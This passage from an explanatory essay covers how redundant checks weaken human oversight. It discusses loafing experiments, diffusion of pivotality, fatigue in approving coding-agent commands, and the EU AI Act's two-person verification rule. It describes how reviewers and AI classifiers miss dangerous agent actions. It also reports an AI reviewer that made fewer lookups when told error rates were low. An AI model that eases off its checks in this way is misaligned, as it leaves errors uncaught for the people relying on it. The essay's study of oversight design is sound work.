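In the first experiment, with 60 people in the analysis, neither inspector saw the other's marks. Cymek found no loafing. People working alone found 3.6 of the nine targets. Pairs found 6.4, or 71%, slightly more than the 65% expected from two independent solo workers.

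In the second experiment, with 57 people, the second inspector saw marks that seemed to come from a highly reliable partner. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, who knew that someone would see their work. In the last block, where the marks stopped, second inspectors found about as many of the nine targets (3.1) as people working alone (3.2). They also raised fewer false alarms. Pairs found 6.1 targets, so redundancy helped here too.

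Showing the first verdict weakened the second check more in a 2022 study by Cymek and Manzey, in which participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing other tasks. Second inspectors who saw a reliable partner's ratings checked much less, while those who couldn't see them didn't reduce their effort. Cymek suggests that a high workload makes people more likely to rely on a partner. If so, users of coding agents may also check less carefully, since they approve commands in the middle of other work.

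### When refusing seems pointless

People may change what they are willing to do as well as how hard they look. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) offered 252 people €10 if they agreed to the killing of a healthy laboratory mouse. Participants learned only afterwards that the mice were surplus animals that the laboratory would otherwise have killed.

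Of the 124 people who decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. The other 128 decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and if anyone in a group took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. In these groups, 58.6% of people took the money, and every mouse died. People who thought their refusal was less likely to save the mice took the money more often.

Falk and colleagues explain the choice with a simple rule. Let $c$ be the moral cost a person attaches to the deaths, measured in multiples of the value of €10, and $p$ the probability that everyone else refuses, so that the person's choice is pivotal. Someone who cares only about consequences takes the money if

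$$p\,c \le 1.$$

Someone deciding alone has $p = 1$. At $p = 0.1$, a person refuses only if the deaths seem at least ten times as bad as losing €10. Not everyone reasons like this, since 17.9% of those who were certain they weren't pivotal refused anyway.

The result held up when Falk and colleagues replaced the mice with donations to a charity for children with cancer. The share of people who chose selfishly was 39.7% among those deciding alone and 58.3% among those in groups. The group figure rose another 12.5 percentage points when the groups repeated the task after learning that someone had destroyed the donation. In a version where people decided in turn and saw the earlier choices, about 95% of those who came after a selfish choice also chose selfishly.

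A reviewer deciding how carefully to read faces a similar calculation. Careful reading is worthwhile if the harm it might prevent, multiplied by the chance that the other check misses it, outweighs the effort. With a classifier that misses 11%, the harm must be about nine times as large to justify the same effort as it would without a classifier. This is a sensible way to allocate attention as long as the reviewer's belief about the classifier is correct.

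But in these experiments one selfish person was enough to cause the harm, so a participant could think that someone else would do it anyway. With two vetoes, one careful person is enough to prevent the harm, so a reviewer can never say that refusing would have been useless, but may be tempted to think that the other reviewer will catch the problem. Falk and colleagues' results apply more directly to a company where any one of eight managers can approve a deletion, and a manager who refuses knows that the agent can ask another.

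### Fatigue, trust and overcorrection

Testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86% of the dangerous commands even without backup, so something other than loafing must explain most of the misses. Recent work on AI agents points to habit and overload. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had not told them enough to judge (some reports fell into both groups). The paper gives the example of a prompt to run a set-up script, which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains.

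*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that sending that reviewer more actions can make the outcome worse. When it does, the safest policy sends only some of them. The result comes from a model with no human participants, but it fits the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's sessions. It also suggests that the two checks would work better together if the classifier handled the routine commands and asked the person only about the few that depend on what the user wanted.

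Users also become less attentive when an AI does well. A user quoted in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described checking an AI's work at first, but "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another user started checking more carefully again after catching the AI citing an article that did not exist. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

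AI reviewers can show the same pattern. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked financial drafts by looking up the nine original figures. When told that 3% of the drafts contained errors, although the true rate was 30%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups per draft. It corrected every error that its lookups exposed, so it missed errors because it didn't look, whereas people in the circuit-board study seem to have looked and not noticed. A company that replaces a tired human reviewer with a second AI should therefore be careful about what it tells the second AI about the first one's error rate.

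Some evidence goes the other way. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people steering through rings with an AI teammate made more control movements than people in all-human teams, apparently to compensate for faults they perceived in the AI, and their teams performed worse. Team members had separate controls, so the AI was not a backup in the way a second veto is. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found no detectable change in people's contributions to a group when one member was labeled "AI". A partner's reliability, and whether anyone can see what each person does, may matter more than whether the partner is a machine.

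Approvals are also only one way to exercise control. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. The shares calculated from Anthropic's experiment leave out those interruptions because the experiment counts only responses to a prompt.

None of these studies gives the same people the same dangerous commands with and without a classifier as a backup. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) also describes a comparison between separate conditions, in this case human approval, user-written rules and automated review. To measure how much a backup weakens the human check, researchers would have to randomly assign testers to work with or without one, tell them whether they have one, and plant dangerous commands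 in both groups' work.

### Two people to confirm an identification

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires human redundancy for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority.

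The Act originally applied this duty from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for this category of high-risk system until 2 December 2027 at the latest. The date may therefore have changed, and the current consolidated text gives the one in force. The article lifts the two-person requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception, because many of the most serious identifications take place in these fields.

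Under this rule, either person can veto acting on the match. If both confirm a false match, each is pivotal to the outcome, and neither can say that the other would have gone ahead anyway.

How much protection the second person adds depends on whether the two make mistakes independently. Suppose an officer working alone would wrongly confirm 20% of false matches. Two independent officers would both confirm only 4%. If sharing the task made each officer catch 25% fewer false matches, as in Cymek's 2018 experiments, each would catch 60% instead of 80%, and 16% would get past both, so most of the benefit of the second officer would be lost.

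Unlike at the chemical plant, the software's errors here are the ones most likely to deceive a person too, because it proposes a match when two faces look alike. Suppose half of the false matches are close lookalikes, and each officer wrongly confirms 35% of those and 5% of the rest. Each officer still confirms 20% of false matches overall, but they both confirm the same false match in about 6% of cases, even with no loafing and no communication between them.

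The word "separately" could mean only that two people each record a decision, or also that neither knows the other's. Cymek's results support the second reading, though not overwhelmingly. Hiding the first verdict prevented loafing when people had other work to do, but made little difference to the number of targets found when they had only one task. Hiding it takes almost no effort and makes copying a decision much harder. The 2018 experiments more strongly support also telling each officer that someone will assess their own decisions, not just the pair's. A deployer could do this assessment by adding known false matches to the queue and recording which officer catches them, much as airport scanners insert images of fake weapons into luggage X-rays.
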